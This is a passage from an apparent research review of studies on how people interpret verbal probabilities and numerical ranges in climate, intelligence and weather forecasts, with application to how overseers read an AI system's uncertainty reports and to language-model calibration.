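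The same research group followed up with a nationally representative US survey in 2012 and a study in 24 countries in 2014. The 2014 study used 25 samples and 17 languages, and received almost 11,000 valid responses according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). Readers in every sample placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended. Readers in the 2012 survey barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", with average readings of 54% and 44% according to Wintle and colleagues.

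Printing the ranges helped again in 2014. Budescu reports that it raised the share of estimates inside the official range from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 38% to 48% for "likely". The comparison group had a link to the table of ranges but opened it only about one time in eight.

### Did readers answer with their own beliefs?

Someone who doubts climate science may read that warming is "very likely" to have some effect and answer 50% because that is what they believe, which reveals little about how they understand the phrase. The evidence that people's own views affect their readings in this way is mixed. In the 2009 experiment, attitudes to climate change were not consistently related to the readings. In the two larger studies, the readings did vary with people's ideology and climate beliefs, and the researchers listed motivated reasoning among the causes of the low agreement.

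This objection weakens the claim that readers misunderstand the words, because some of the distance from the official ranges may come from disagreement. It weakens the finding about formats much less. The researchers assigned people to formats at random, so each group should have contained about the same share of doubters. The 2012 survey also found that the benefit of printed ranges didn't depend on ideology or environmental views.

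An overseer's answer could mix interpretation and belief in the same way. If an AI system describes code as "very likely safe" and a programmer gives a probability of 60%, they may have misread the phrase or may distrust the code. An experimenter would need to ask separately what probability the programmer thinks the phrase stands for and how likely they think the code is to be safe.

### Where the best estimate falls

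Participants in the 2014 study gave a lowest, a highest and a best value, so Smithson could compare the midpoint with the linear-vacuous and capital-gains models described earlier. Of the 10,792 responses, he kept the 8,665 in which the best value lay between the other two. The midpoint came within 0.05 of the best value 75.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the capital-gains model and 49.1% for the linear-vacuous model. The three ranked in the same order in all 25 samples. When people gave values for the words outside any climate sentence, the midpoint was that close 80.6% of the time.

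This is the largest body of data on midpoint reading, but it doesn't show how people read a range that someone else gives them, because the respondents supplied the bounds themselves. A person who thinks "likely" means 75% may add and subtract 10 points to get the bounds, which makes the best estimate the midpoint. An overseer who sees "0.40 to 0.95" has to work out a best estimate from the bounds.

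The measure also favours the midpoint when ranges are narrow. If someone's lowest and highest values are less than 10 points apart, their best estimate must lie within 5 points of the middle, however they chose it. The other two models are not guaranteed a close match in this way. A close match also would not always determine a decision. For the range 0.40 to 0.95, any estimate from 0.625 to 0.725 would count as close to the midpoint, but estimates in that band can fall on either side of the programmer's threshold of 0.70.

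### The US intelligence scale

American intelligence agencies use a similar list of words, but its ranges don't overlap. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, for example, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. Wintle and colleagues tested four ways of presenting these ranges on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from published intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability its authors meant.

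The main measure was the overlap between a person's range and the official one, as a share of the total span the two cover. If someone answers 1 to 15% for "very unlikely" and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a span of 19, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with a link to the table, 40% with a box that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, and 66% with the range in brackets. This measure penalises people whose range is narrower than the official one. A later reanalysis removed the penalty and found higher agreement in every format, but the format still made a difference.

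The link and the pop-up box did poorly partly because only about half of the participants in those groups used them. Even among those who did, the average overlap was 44% for the linked table and 49% for the box, well below the result for brackets.

Another measure, the share of best estimates inside the official range, allows a comparison with the climate studies.

| Format | US climate survey, 2012 | 24 countries, 2014 | Intelligence scale, 2019 |
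|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 21% | – | 59% |
| Separate table | 19% | 27% | 64% |
| Pop-up box | – | – | 65% |
| Range beside the word | 30% | 40% | 82% |

Putting the range beside the word worked best each time, though agreement was far higher on the intelligence scale. Wintle and colleagues think that scale's clearer categories are one reason. The samples also differed, since the participants in their study had already signed up to hear about a research project.

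Some of the apparent errors come from the scales themselves. Reading "likely" as 60% fits the American definition but not the IPCC's. In the intelligence experiment, the average best estimate for "likely" was 73%, which is more extreme than the midpoint of the official range. In the 2009 climate experiment, the median was about 70%, which counted as too moderate. People in the two experiments seem to have understood the word in much the same way.

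Budescu therefore recommends changing the definitions as well as printing them. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from what American respondents said the words meant in everyday use, then tested them on the British and Australian answers. About 40% of the estimates agreed with the new ranges, while 26% agreed with the IPCC's. He also proposes ranges that don't overlap, and would let authors print a narrower range when the evidence allows it.

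A later experiment tested whether the words on NATO's scale are needed. On that scale, "likely" means 60 to 90% and "unlikely" means 10 to 40%. About 1,200 Canadians and Americans read a forecast that used a word, a word with its range, or the range alone. Those who saw only the word gave a median estimate of about 50% for both terms. The range alone worked as well as the word and range together.

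Many people who answered 50% seem to have meant "don't know". In the group that saw only a word, 11% of people gave 50% as their best estimate with no spread around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Without the people who answered 50%, the medians fell inside NATO's ranges, although readings of the words remained somewhat more moderate than readings of the numbers. Some of the shift towards 50% in the climate studies may have the same cause.

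### Words and numbers in a money decision

People who agree on what a word means may still make different decisions. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that would pay 200 pence or nothing. One group learned the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and the other as the IPCC term, such as "likely". Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. A computer then drew a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than the price, so participants did best by naming what the ticket was worth to them.

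People asked for less money for a ticket when the chance was given in words instead of a number. To check whether misreading the words explained this, Bodenberger and Thommes took participants whose own translation of the words was close to the intended number and compared them with people, matched by age and gender, who had seen the number. The gap remained, at about 14 pence for a 50% chance and 23 pence for a 75% chance, where the ticket's average payout was 150 pence. The differences at 1%, 25% and 99% were not statistically significant.

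They attribute the gap to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose probabilities are unclear. A programmer might likewise read "likely safe" as 75%, above the threshold, and still treat the change as riskier than one with a stated probability of 75%. The evidence is modest. Only 51 people saw numbers, and the differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard before the matching. Participants also wanted about 75 pence to sell a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, which was worth 2 pence on average, so many may not have understood the pricing task. The experiment compared words with exact numbers, so it does not show whether a printed range would have the same effect as a word.

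### Probability words in language models

AI systems often express uncertainty in words too, so an overseer needs to know whether the systems use those words as people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some English expressions of uncertainty but not others.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but generally gave higher numbers for the rest. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If a model calls a fault "unlikely",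 a human reader will tend to assume a lower probability than the model would assign to that word, and may be falsely reassured.

The models were more consistent than people in one respect. The probabilities given to "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100%. The models' average numbers add up to about 96%, compared with about 85% for people.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use probability words consistently. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number on average, while the much smaller Mistral-7B was off by 27 points, more than the 25 it would have been off by if it had always answered 50. Within model families, larger versions usually did better, so this inconsistency is mainly a problem with small models.

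These tests present each word by itself, but context can change the number a model assigns. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement they judged true. This effect was much larger in models than in people. Climate beliefs may have had a similar influence on people's answers in the human studies.

A model can also interpret a word correctly and still use it for answers that are correct less often than the word implies. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected answers in which GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in words, and fitted a number to each expression to predict which answers were correct. For science questions, "almost certain" got 0.68, compared with 0.92 in human ratings, and "very likely" got 0.36, compared with 0.85. The exact values are not very reliable.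 "Likely" got 0, and "very likely" got the same value as "can" and "reasonable to assume", which suggests that there were few examples of each. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared words with numbers more directly in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* and found that a model's stated number isn't always better calibrated than its wording. They had people rate the confidence conveyed by thousands of hedged sentences, then used the ratings to train a small model that scores the confidence of an answer's wording. On a set of hard factual questions, the confidence in GPT-5-mini's ordinary wording differed from its accuracy by 48 points on average. Asking GPT-5-mini to hedge when uncertain reduced the gap to 34 points, and asking it for a number reduced the gap to 29. On two easier sets, the gaps were 21 and 23 points for hedged wording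 and 32 and 33 for numbers.

Developers can also choose words based on how people interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to hedging phrases according to how people read them on average. This corrects a mismatch with the average reader, but individual readers differ widely. In Bodenberger and Thommes's experiment, people translated "likely" into probabilities ranging from 25% to 100%.

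## Intelligence forecasts: ranges around a probability

An intelligence analyst who warns of a possible terrorist attack has to convey the probability of a single event, as an AI system does when it judges a code change. American agencies have a standard list of words for this, which Wintle and colleagues tested. Psychologists have also studied forecasts that state a probability range in numbers.

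Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, reported three studies in which people read mock forecasts. They concluded that ranges may have advantages over point estimates, because readers given ranges seemed less swayed by the story in the report and were more forgiving when the forecast turned out badly. Dieckmann's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (2007), describes in much more detail three experiments with matching findings, which are probably the same three studies.

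| Readers | What they read | Best estimates, with ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 305 people from an Oregon community | One report | 5% (1–10%), 20% (10–30%) |
| 87 people, mostly graduate and law students | Four reports | 1% (0.1–5%), 5% (0.5–10%), 10% (1–20%) |
| 81 people, mostly undergraduates | Four reports, after learning that the attacks had happened | 1%, 5%, 10% |

A typical report was about a page long. It listed evidence, such as an intercepted phone call and an attempt to buy explosives, and ended with the probability of an attack in the next six months. Some readers saw only a point estimate, such as 5%. Others saw the same estimate with a range showing how low and how high the probability could be. All of them therefore had a point estimate, unlike a programmer who sees only "0.40 to 0.95".

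### The pull of the story

In the second experiment, readers judged the chance of each attack from 0 to 100% and rated how credible and coherent the evidence was from 0 to 10. People who found the evidence more convincing thought an attack more likely, but this link was weaker among those who saw ranges. Among readers given a point estimate, the judged chance was about 21% higher for each extra point on the evidence rating (12% instead of 10%, for example). Among those given a range, it was about 8% higher. Dieckmann had expected the opposite, because readers without a single number might rely more on the evidence.

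If this holds for AI systems, it could be useful, because a programmer may find the written explanation attached to a system's probability convincing even when the code is unsafe. But the programmer would benefit only by relying more on the probability instead, which the readers in the experiment didn't do. The next table compares two groups whose reports had the same wording apart from the range. The readings are robust averages, which give little weight to extreme answers.

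| Best estimate | Typical reading, point estimate only | Typical reading, with range | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 24% | 20% |

People who saw only a point estimate typically gave a number within a few points of it. Those who also saw a range typically gave a number above the top of the range. Two of their three typical answers were close to the 25% that people gave when a report contained no numbers. Weighting the endpoints can't fully explain answers above the range, since even someone who used only the upper end would have answered 5, 10 or 20%. Some people may have used the scale to express how likely an attack felt rather than a literal percentage.

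These figures are imprecise because each group had only 29 people. The means also differed little between the two formats, because a minority of those who saw point estimates gave very high numbers. Even so, the range seems to have weakened the influence of both the number and the story. The finding about the story is also limited because Dieckmann measured how convincing people found the evidence but did not vary it. Readers who already thought an attack likely may have rated the evidence more highly for that reason.

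### Ranges at low and high probabilities

In the first experiment, people rated how useful the report was, how knowledgeable the analyst seemed and how much they trusted the analyst. Reports with a range got clearly better ratings when the best estimate was 20% than when it was 5%, mostly because people rated them as more useful. Ratings of the other formats differed little between the two probabilities. Dieckmann and colleagues summarise this as a preference for ranges at the higher probability and for point estimates at the lower one.

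Dieckmann's explanation is that people find small probabilities hard to understand, so a range of them is of little use. Another possible explanation is that the lower range is wider in relative terms. The top of the 1–10% range is ten times the bottom, while the top of the 10–30% range is only three times the bottom. An official might respond very differently to a 1% threat than to a 10% threat, which would be a good reason to find the lower range less helpful. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the lower range had both smaller probabilities and a greater relative width.

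The preference may also be fragile. Only about 35 people saw a range at each level. In the second experiment, where the best estimates went no higher than 10%, people rated the forecasts about equally useful with and without a range. A "high" probability in these studies was 20%, so we can infer little from them about a range like 0.40 to 0.95.

### The shape inside a range

Someone who reads a range has to imagine how likely each value inside it is. One person may picture a bell shape (a normal distribution), with the middle values most likely, while another may think every value is equally likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found in three studies that these pictures vary a great deal from person to person. The pictures were similar whether the range was for a probability or for an outcome, so evidence about ranges of rainfall or temperature may also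 apply to an AI system's probability range. People with better number skills were more likely to picture a bell shape, as were people who saw a best estimate along with the range. Simple graphics made people's pictures more alike.

The stated chance that an interval contains the outcome also affects how people interpret the interval. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave students the average yearly rainfall in four invented towns, with an interval for each. For example, one town might have a 95% chance that a year's rainfall would be within 12 inches of the average. The students quickly estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. All four intervals came from the same bell curve, so the right answers were always about 38%, 68% and 86%.

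For each student and interval, Rinne and Mazzocco worked out which of three shapes best matched the answers. The table gives the number of students, out of 194, whose answers best matched each shape.

| Interval | Bell | Flat | Sharply peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of being within 5 inches | 79 | 32 | 83 |
| 75% chance of being within 7 inches | 78 | 48 | 68 |
| 90% chance of being within 10 inches | 54 | 85 | 55 |
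| 95% chance of being within 12 inches | 38 | 94 | 62 |

The wider intervals made a flat picture much more common. Outcomes near the ends of a 95% interval are rare, so narrowing it from 12 inches either side to 10 lowers the chance only from 95% to 90%. Many students seem to have reduced the chance in proportion to the width. By that reasoning, the chance of rainfall within 6 inches of the midpoint would be half of 95%, or about 48%. The right answer is 68%, but the students with flat pictures gave about 48% on average.

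Skill with numbers didn't prevent this error. With the 95% interval, 52% of the students who scored high on a short maths test gave answers that fitted a flat shape, compared with 35% of those who scored low. With the 60% interval, high scorers were more likely than low scorers to picture a bell and less likely to picture a sharp peak. These results partly conflict with Dieckmann and colleagues' finding that numerate people tend to picture a bell. Students who are good at maths may be quicker to apply a rule of proportion, which produces a flat shape. Rinne and Mazzocco inferred each shape from only three answers, so they warn that individual classifications are rough.

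Some people also assume a flat distribution when they read graphs. Wilmer and Kerns used a drawing-based measure to study how people picture the data behind bar graphs of averages. One in three viewers assumed that the data were spread about evenly over their whole range.

None of the three candidate truth features gave a value between 0.50 and 0.85, so neither a flat distribution nor a bell curve would describe them correctly. A programmer who pictures a flat distribution from 0.40 to 0.95 puts 64% of the weight in that band, and one who pictures a bell curve puts even more there. Adding a best estimate of 0.75 might make this worse by encouraging the programmer to picture a bell curve around a value that no candidate supports.

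A verbal label, such as "high uncertainty", may also help. *Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that labels can draw attention to uncertainty that people might overlook in a complex display of numbers. However, some participants gave the labels too much weight and made choices inconsistent with their own values. Numerical ranges also worked better when the question was about a specific outcome.

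### Readers who want a particular answer

If a range doesn't indicate which values are more likely, readers can assume whatever distribution suits them. Two studies published in 2017 found that people's motives and worldviews affected which values they thought were likely within an ambiguous range. Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability did not explain the effect, which was weaker when the correct interpretation was made clear.

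Suppose the programmer has promised to deliver the new payment software by Friday. They read "0.40 to 0.95" and assume that the values become steadily more likely towards the top. Their best estimate is then about 0.77, above the 0.70 threshold, so they approve. A colleague who will have to repair any damage assumes the reverse, arrives at 0.58 and rejects. Both interpretations are consistent with the report. A point estimate of 0.75 would leave less room for such different readings, although a motivated reader could still disbelieve it.

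A weather forecaster can weaken the effect by stating that values near the middle are the most likely. A developer can't do the same for the candidate truth features, because nobody knows how much to trust each one. Showing the full list would keep people from wrongly assuming a bell curve, but a programmer who wants to approve could still point out that the candidates support approval by two to one.

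The bank could instead set a rule before anyone sees the report, such as auditing whenever the range extends both above and below 0.70. The programmer's picture of the range would then not affect the decision. The rule would lead to some unnecessary audits, and more of them if the system's ranges are usually wide.

### Blame after a bad outcome

If an intelligence analyst gives an attack a 5% chance and it happens, critics can cite the 5% against the analyst. Dieckmann lists fear of such criticism among the possible reasons why analysts prefer words to exact numbers. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes a similar motive in everyday speech, where cautious wording protects speakers from blame if they are wrong.

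The third experiment tested whether a range gives similar protection. Participants first learned that a bomb had killed hundreds of people and that extra security would probably have prevented the attack. They then read a forecast written three weeks before the attack and rated, from 0 to 10, how much blame the analysts deserved and how credible the source was. Twenty-seven participants read each format.

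| Format | Blame | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| "The probability is 5%" | 5.05 | 5.23 |
| "We are 5% sure" | 4.78 | 5.77 |
| Best estimate with a range | 4.14 | 6.55 |

(The figures are averages over the reports with best estimates of 1, 5 and 10%.)

The difference in blame was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and it doesn't seem to be due just to the higher numbers that a range includes. A range with a best estimate of 5% and an upper end of 10% attracted less blame (3.70) than a plain estimate of 10% did (4.85 or 4.41, depending on the wording).

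The difference in credibility was significant, but the range may not have caused it. All three groups also read the same report with no numbers. The group that saw ranges in its other reports rated this one's credibility at 6.85, while the other two groups rated it at 5.58 and 5.68. That gap is about as large as the gap for the reports with numbers. Either this group happened to be more trusting, or seeing ranges in the other reports improved its opinion of the analysts in general.

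Analysts were blamed almost exactly as much when their reports left out a probability (4.67 on average) as when they included one.

Less blame is a good thing only if the blame was undeserved. A single attack can't prove a forecast of 5% wrong, since one in twenty such events should happen. If fear of unfair blame keeps analysts from giving probabilities, a format that reduces blame could lead to more informative reports. Participants also blamed analysts more for lower estimates, which Dieckmann takes as a sign that some participants misunderstood probability. That seems too harsh, because an attack is stronger evidence against a forecaster who said 1% than against one who said 10%. The squared error is also larger for the 1% forecast (0.98 against 0.81).

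A source can widen its ranges to escape criticism. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* explains that researchers who measure forecasting accuracy generally need a clearly described event and a numerical probability. If an AI system reports a probability of "0.40 to 0.95" that a code change will work and the change fails, the system's squared error could be from 0.16 to 0.90, depending on which value counts as the forecast. A developer could defend the system by pointing to the 0.40 after a failure and to the 0.95 after a success.

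In Dieckmann's experiments, though, the report still included the best estimate, and anyone could score a best estimate of 5% the same way with or without a range around it. Less blame therefore need not mean less accountability, provided the source commits to a best estimate as well as a range. Friedman and colleagues describe scholars and practitioners who would object to this requirement because they think explicit probabilities make subjective judgements seem more rigorous than they are. The objection has some force for the candidate truth features, because the average of 0.75 depends on weights that nobody can justify. Recording each candidate's probability would avoid the problem, since developers could then score every candidate separately once they knew whether the change was safe.

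Blame is also useful to an overseer, because a programmer who blames the system for a failure may investigate it or rely on it less next time. If the programmer sees that the range allowed for failure, they may carry on as before. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because its participants were judging someone else's forecast after a disaster. They hadn't acted on the forecast themselves or had to decide whether to trust the same source again.

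## Weather and climate forecasts given as intervals

A forecast for a winter night can give just a single temperature or also show how uncertain that temperature is. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues have tested whether untrained people make better decisions when the forecast includes the uncertainty. In their main experiments, people had to act on the forecasts and bear the consequences, whereas most of the climate and intelligence studies only asked people what they thought a report meant.

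### Salting the roads

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the fullest account of the group's main decision task. In one experiment, 304 students managed an imaginary road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Students who managed their budgets well earned a few real dollars.

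Salting is worth its cost when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%. At a 40% chance, for example, leaving the roads unsalted has an expected cost of $2,400. LeClerc compared the expected cost of each decision with that of the best decision, so a lucky gamble didn't count as a good choice.

Every forecast gave an expected temperature, and three of the four groups also saw additional information. The forecasts were off by an average of about 3°F on half of the days and about 6°F on the other half. The next table shows average daily losses, compared with the best decisions, for students who received the more accurate forecasts before the less accurate ones.

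| What students saw | Loss, accurate forecasts | Loss, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and a recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and "20% chance" of freezing | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and "20 out of 100 days like this" | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw a chance of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. They also handled a doubling of the forecast errors better. LeClerc looked at days when salting was the right choice with either set of forecasts. Students who saw the chance of freezing salted on 64% of these days with the accurate forecasts and 72% with the inaccurate ones. Among students who saw only the temperature, the share fell from 63% to 58%.

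The recommendation came from an imaginary computer system that always applied the 17% rule, so anyone who followed it would have made the best decision every time. But the students who received it did not do significantly better than those who saw only a temperature. LeClerc suggests that they may have distrusted it because nobody had explained the rule and the system often recommended salting on nights that stayed above freezing. A programmer might react similarly to an AI system that recommends rejecting a code change without explanation, especially if most of the changes it flags turn out to be harmless.

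Seeing the chance of freezing didn't help students find the right threshold. When the chance was between 17 and 23%, students who saw it salted less often than those who didn't. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw a chance described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty, and those who reported a cutoff put it at about 27 to 31% on average. However, mistakes near the threshold cost little, since failing to salt at a 20% chance adds only $200 to the expected cost.

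The benefit depended on the order of the forecasts, which is a more serious limitation. Among students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust, even after the forecasts improved. Likewise, an overseer who first receives poor reports from an AI system might benefit little from a better format later.

A chance of freezing is also a point estimate of a probability. The experiment therefore supports telling the programmer "0.75" instead of just "safe", but it doesn't show whether "0.40 to 0.95" would be even better.

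### Temperature intervals

Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, gave people forecasts with, for example, an 80% interval for the temperature. Across three experiments, people who saw intervals were more decisive, identified unreliable forecasts better, and expected a narrower range of outcomes than people who saw a single temperature. People seem to assume that a single temperature is uncertain, and they may imagine more uncertainty than there is.

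The width of an interval can change the right decision even if the best estimate stays the same. Suppose the forecast low is 36°F and the possible temperatures follow a bell curve. With an 80% interval of 33 to 39°F, the chance of freezing is about 4%, so salting the roads in LeClerc's task isn't worthwhile. With an 80% interval of 30 to 42°F, the chance is about 20%, and salting is worthwhile. Readers can benefit without doing this calculation by checking whether the freezing point lies inside the interval. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) found that the advantage of intervals over point estimates extends well beyond students and doesn't depend on education.

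*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) describes a study by Savelli and Joslyn in which people misread intervals shown in a drawing. The forecasts showed the daytime high and the night-time low, with a bracket marking the 80% interval. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants thought that the top of the bracket was the daytime high and the bottom was the night-time low. Weather websites often show the day's high and low, so these participants may have seen what they expected to see.

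The researchers tried several changes to the drawing, including dashed lines, blurred ends and a key inside it, but people still made the mistake. When text replaced the drawing, 94% of people identified the high and low correctly. The mistake led to some poor decisions about weather warnings, but overall, decisions were about as good with the bracket as with the text.

Joslyn's group calls this a deterministic construal error, which means mistaking an expression of uncertainty for a definite amount. In one study, a third of professional forecasters made this error, thinking that stronger colours on a chart of rain probability meant heavier rain. Single probabilities can cause the same confusion. When German respondents read that there was a 30% chance of rain, most thought it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

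A programmer might similarly misread "0.40 to 0.95" as the scores of two parts of the code, or as an improvement after a fix. Experimenters will miss such errors if they tell participants beforehand that the numbers express uncertainty. It is safer to first ask an open question about what the report means, as *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* recommends.

### Trust in climate projections

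When climate scientists give different estimates, the public may conclude that they disagree about whether the climate is changing. In *Climate Projections and Uncertainty Communication*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2016) suggest that uncertainty estimates could help by showing that some of the variation comes from uncertainty that scientists can quantify.

LeClerc tested how intervals affect trust in climate projections in two surveys. Participants read projections of a 3°F rise in temperature and a 6-inch rise in sea level, and half of them also saw a 90% interval around each figure. Among 784 readers of a weather blog, the intervals raised average trust by 0.20 points for temperature and 0.25 for sea level. Among 806 online workers, they raised it by 0.19 points for both. These gains are small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The intervals had no effect on how concerned the online workers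 were about the changes.

LeClerc offers two explanations for the extra trust in intervals. Readers already know that long-range projections are uncertain, so an interval may seem more realistic to them. An interval is also more likely than a single number to include what the reader already believes. If the second explanation is right, extra trust isn't necessarily a good sign. Most programmers' prior guesses about a code change would fall between 0.40 and 0.95, so they could agree with the report without learning anything from it.

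According to research co-authored by Jon Krosnick, scientists who give a likely range of futures may gain credibility, but they may lose it again if they add that nobody can quantify the full consequences (Stanford News, 2019). The research also seems to have found that people trust a worst-case prediction less than a complete range, even when both come with a best estimate, which is a point against worst-case reports. The first finding suggests that a developer who gives a range and admits that perhaps none of the candidate truth features track the truth will lose some of the programmer's trust, which would be appropriate in that case.

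### Two readings of a wide interval

A forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35 and +35°C is almost certain to be right, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to wear. Widening an interval makes it more likely to contain the outcome, but also suggests that the forecaster doesn't know much.

Løhre and Teigen (2017), in *Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts*, found in five experiments that people interpret interval width in two ways. Participants either judged a forecast's confidence from its interval or judged the interval's width from the forecast's confidence. Some thought wide intervals were more probable, which Løhre and Teigen call a distributional response. Others gave an associative response, treating wide intervals as more uncertain. Distributional responses were somewhat more common when people could compare wide and narrow intervals,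 while associative responses were slightly more common when each person judged only one. An overseer usually sees one report at a time, which is more like judging a single interval.

The wording of the question has a larger effect. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed people forecasts from two teams of climate scientists, such as warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C from one team and 2.2 to 5.4°C from the other. Most people asked which forecast "conveys more uncertainty" picked the wide one. When the question was which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% picked the wide one, and about 25% picked the narrow one. The wide interval contains the narrow one, so it can't be less likely to be correct.

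Across both types of question, 45% of responses treated the narrow interval as more certain and 26% treated the wide one as more certain. In another experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo and asked how intuitive, natural and logical each was. The students preferred the idea that wide intervals signal uncertainty, by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale.

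Stating the chance that an interval contains the outcome can reverse people's judgement of which forecaster is more certain. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked people to compare two geologists, one who gave a narrow interval and one who gave a wide interval. When the forecasts came without probabilities, 88% thought the geologist with the narrow interval was more certain. In a second experiment, about a flood, the narrow interval came with a probability of 50% and the wide one with 90%, and 87% thought the geologist with the wide interval was more certain.

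Developers can't use this remedy for the candidate truth features, because the range from 0.40 to 0.95 has no stated chance of containing the right value. If they find a fourth candidate that gives 0.20, the range widens to 0.20 to 0.95. The wider range is more likely to include the value from whichever feature tracks the truth, but many programmers would probably conclude only that the system had become less sure.

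Løhre and colleagues warn that wide intervals may undermine trust in climate scientists, while LeClerc found that intervals increase trust. These findings are compatible because LeClerc compared giving an interval with giving none, while Løhre and colleagues compared wide intervals with narrow ones. People may prefer a forecast with an interval to one without, and still trust a forecaster more when the interval is narrow.

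Width also affects how cautiously people act. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* reports two experiments in which people allocated resources based on forecasts of night-time temperatures. They were more cautious when they learned that the forecasters were less confident. One of the experiments also showed them the spread of possible temperatures. A wider spread made them more cautious too, and it had a larger effect than the forecasters' confidence.

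### Reports that give only one end

A forecaster who thinks La Niña has an 80% chance of occurring can truthfully describe the chance as "more than 70%" or "less than 90%". In *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, Hohle and Teigen (2018) found in three experiments that lower bounds like "more than 70%" make people think about why an event might happen, while upper bounds like "less than 90%" make them think about why it might not. People who read that a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its size mostly gave reasons why it would melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down. Readers can also take the wording as a clue to what the forecaster believes and whether the probability is rising or falling.

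Halberg and Teigen (2009), in *Framing of imprecise quantities*, found in three studies that lower limits ("more than $50,000") were generally more common than upper limits ("less than $60,000") and seemed more appropriate. One reason is that larger amounts include smaller ones, since someone who earns $55,000 has also earned $50,000. An upper limit works more like a denial, suggesting that someone might have expected more, and sounds natural mainly for small amounts. *The taming of uncertainty* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2019) presents counts from Google News in which "less than x percent chance" almost never appears with a number above 50.

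These findings create a problem for worst-case reports, which developers might use to make the programmer careful. Writing the worst case as "at least a 40% chance of being safe" draws attention to safety. So does the equivalent "at most a 60% chance of a fault", because "at most" draws attention to the possibility that there is no fault. "At least a 5% chance of a fault" would draw attention to danger, but it comes from the most favourable candidate, the one at 0.95. A plain "0.40 in the worst case" would avoid both "at least" and "at most".

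### Just inside and just outside

The ends of an interval also affect how people judge a forecast after the event. Teigen and colleagues told 180 Norwegian students about two hydrologists who had predicted how much the water in a lake would rise. One predicted 40 cm and the other 20 to 60 cm. Different groups of students then learned that the water had risen by 40, 50, 60 or 70 cm, and rated how accurate each forecast was.

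Students rated the 40 cm forecast lower the further the outcome was from 40 cm. They rated the interval forecast about the same for outcomes of 40, 50 and 60 cm, but lower for 70 cm. They treated the interval as a category, so the difference between 60 and 70 cm mattered much more than the difference between 50 and 60 cm. Teigen and colleagues call this the boundary effect. Students' trust in the second hydrologist and their view of his expertise followed the same pattern.

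It occurs even when the ends of the interval are arbitrary. In the flood experiment, one geologist gave a 50% chance that the water would extend 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. These forecasts agree almost perfectly, because a bell curve with half of its area between 4 and 7 km has 90% of it between about 1.8 and 9.2 km. The water then extended 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the group. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the correctness of the wide forecast 6.06 on average and that of the narrow one 3.17, although a 50% interval should miss half the time.

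People may even prefer a forecast whose best estimate is less accurate. In another version, the water extended 8 km. One geologist had predicted 2 to 8 km, with 5 km most likely, and another 5 to 7 km, with 6 km most likely. People rated the first forecast as more correct even though its best estimate was further from the outcome. The boundary effect disappeared when a forecaster described the top value as something that "can" happen. People still judged a forecast that the lake "can" rise by 60 cm as fairly accurate when it rose by 70 cm.

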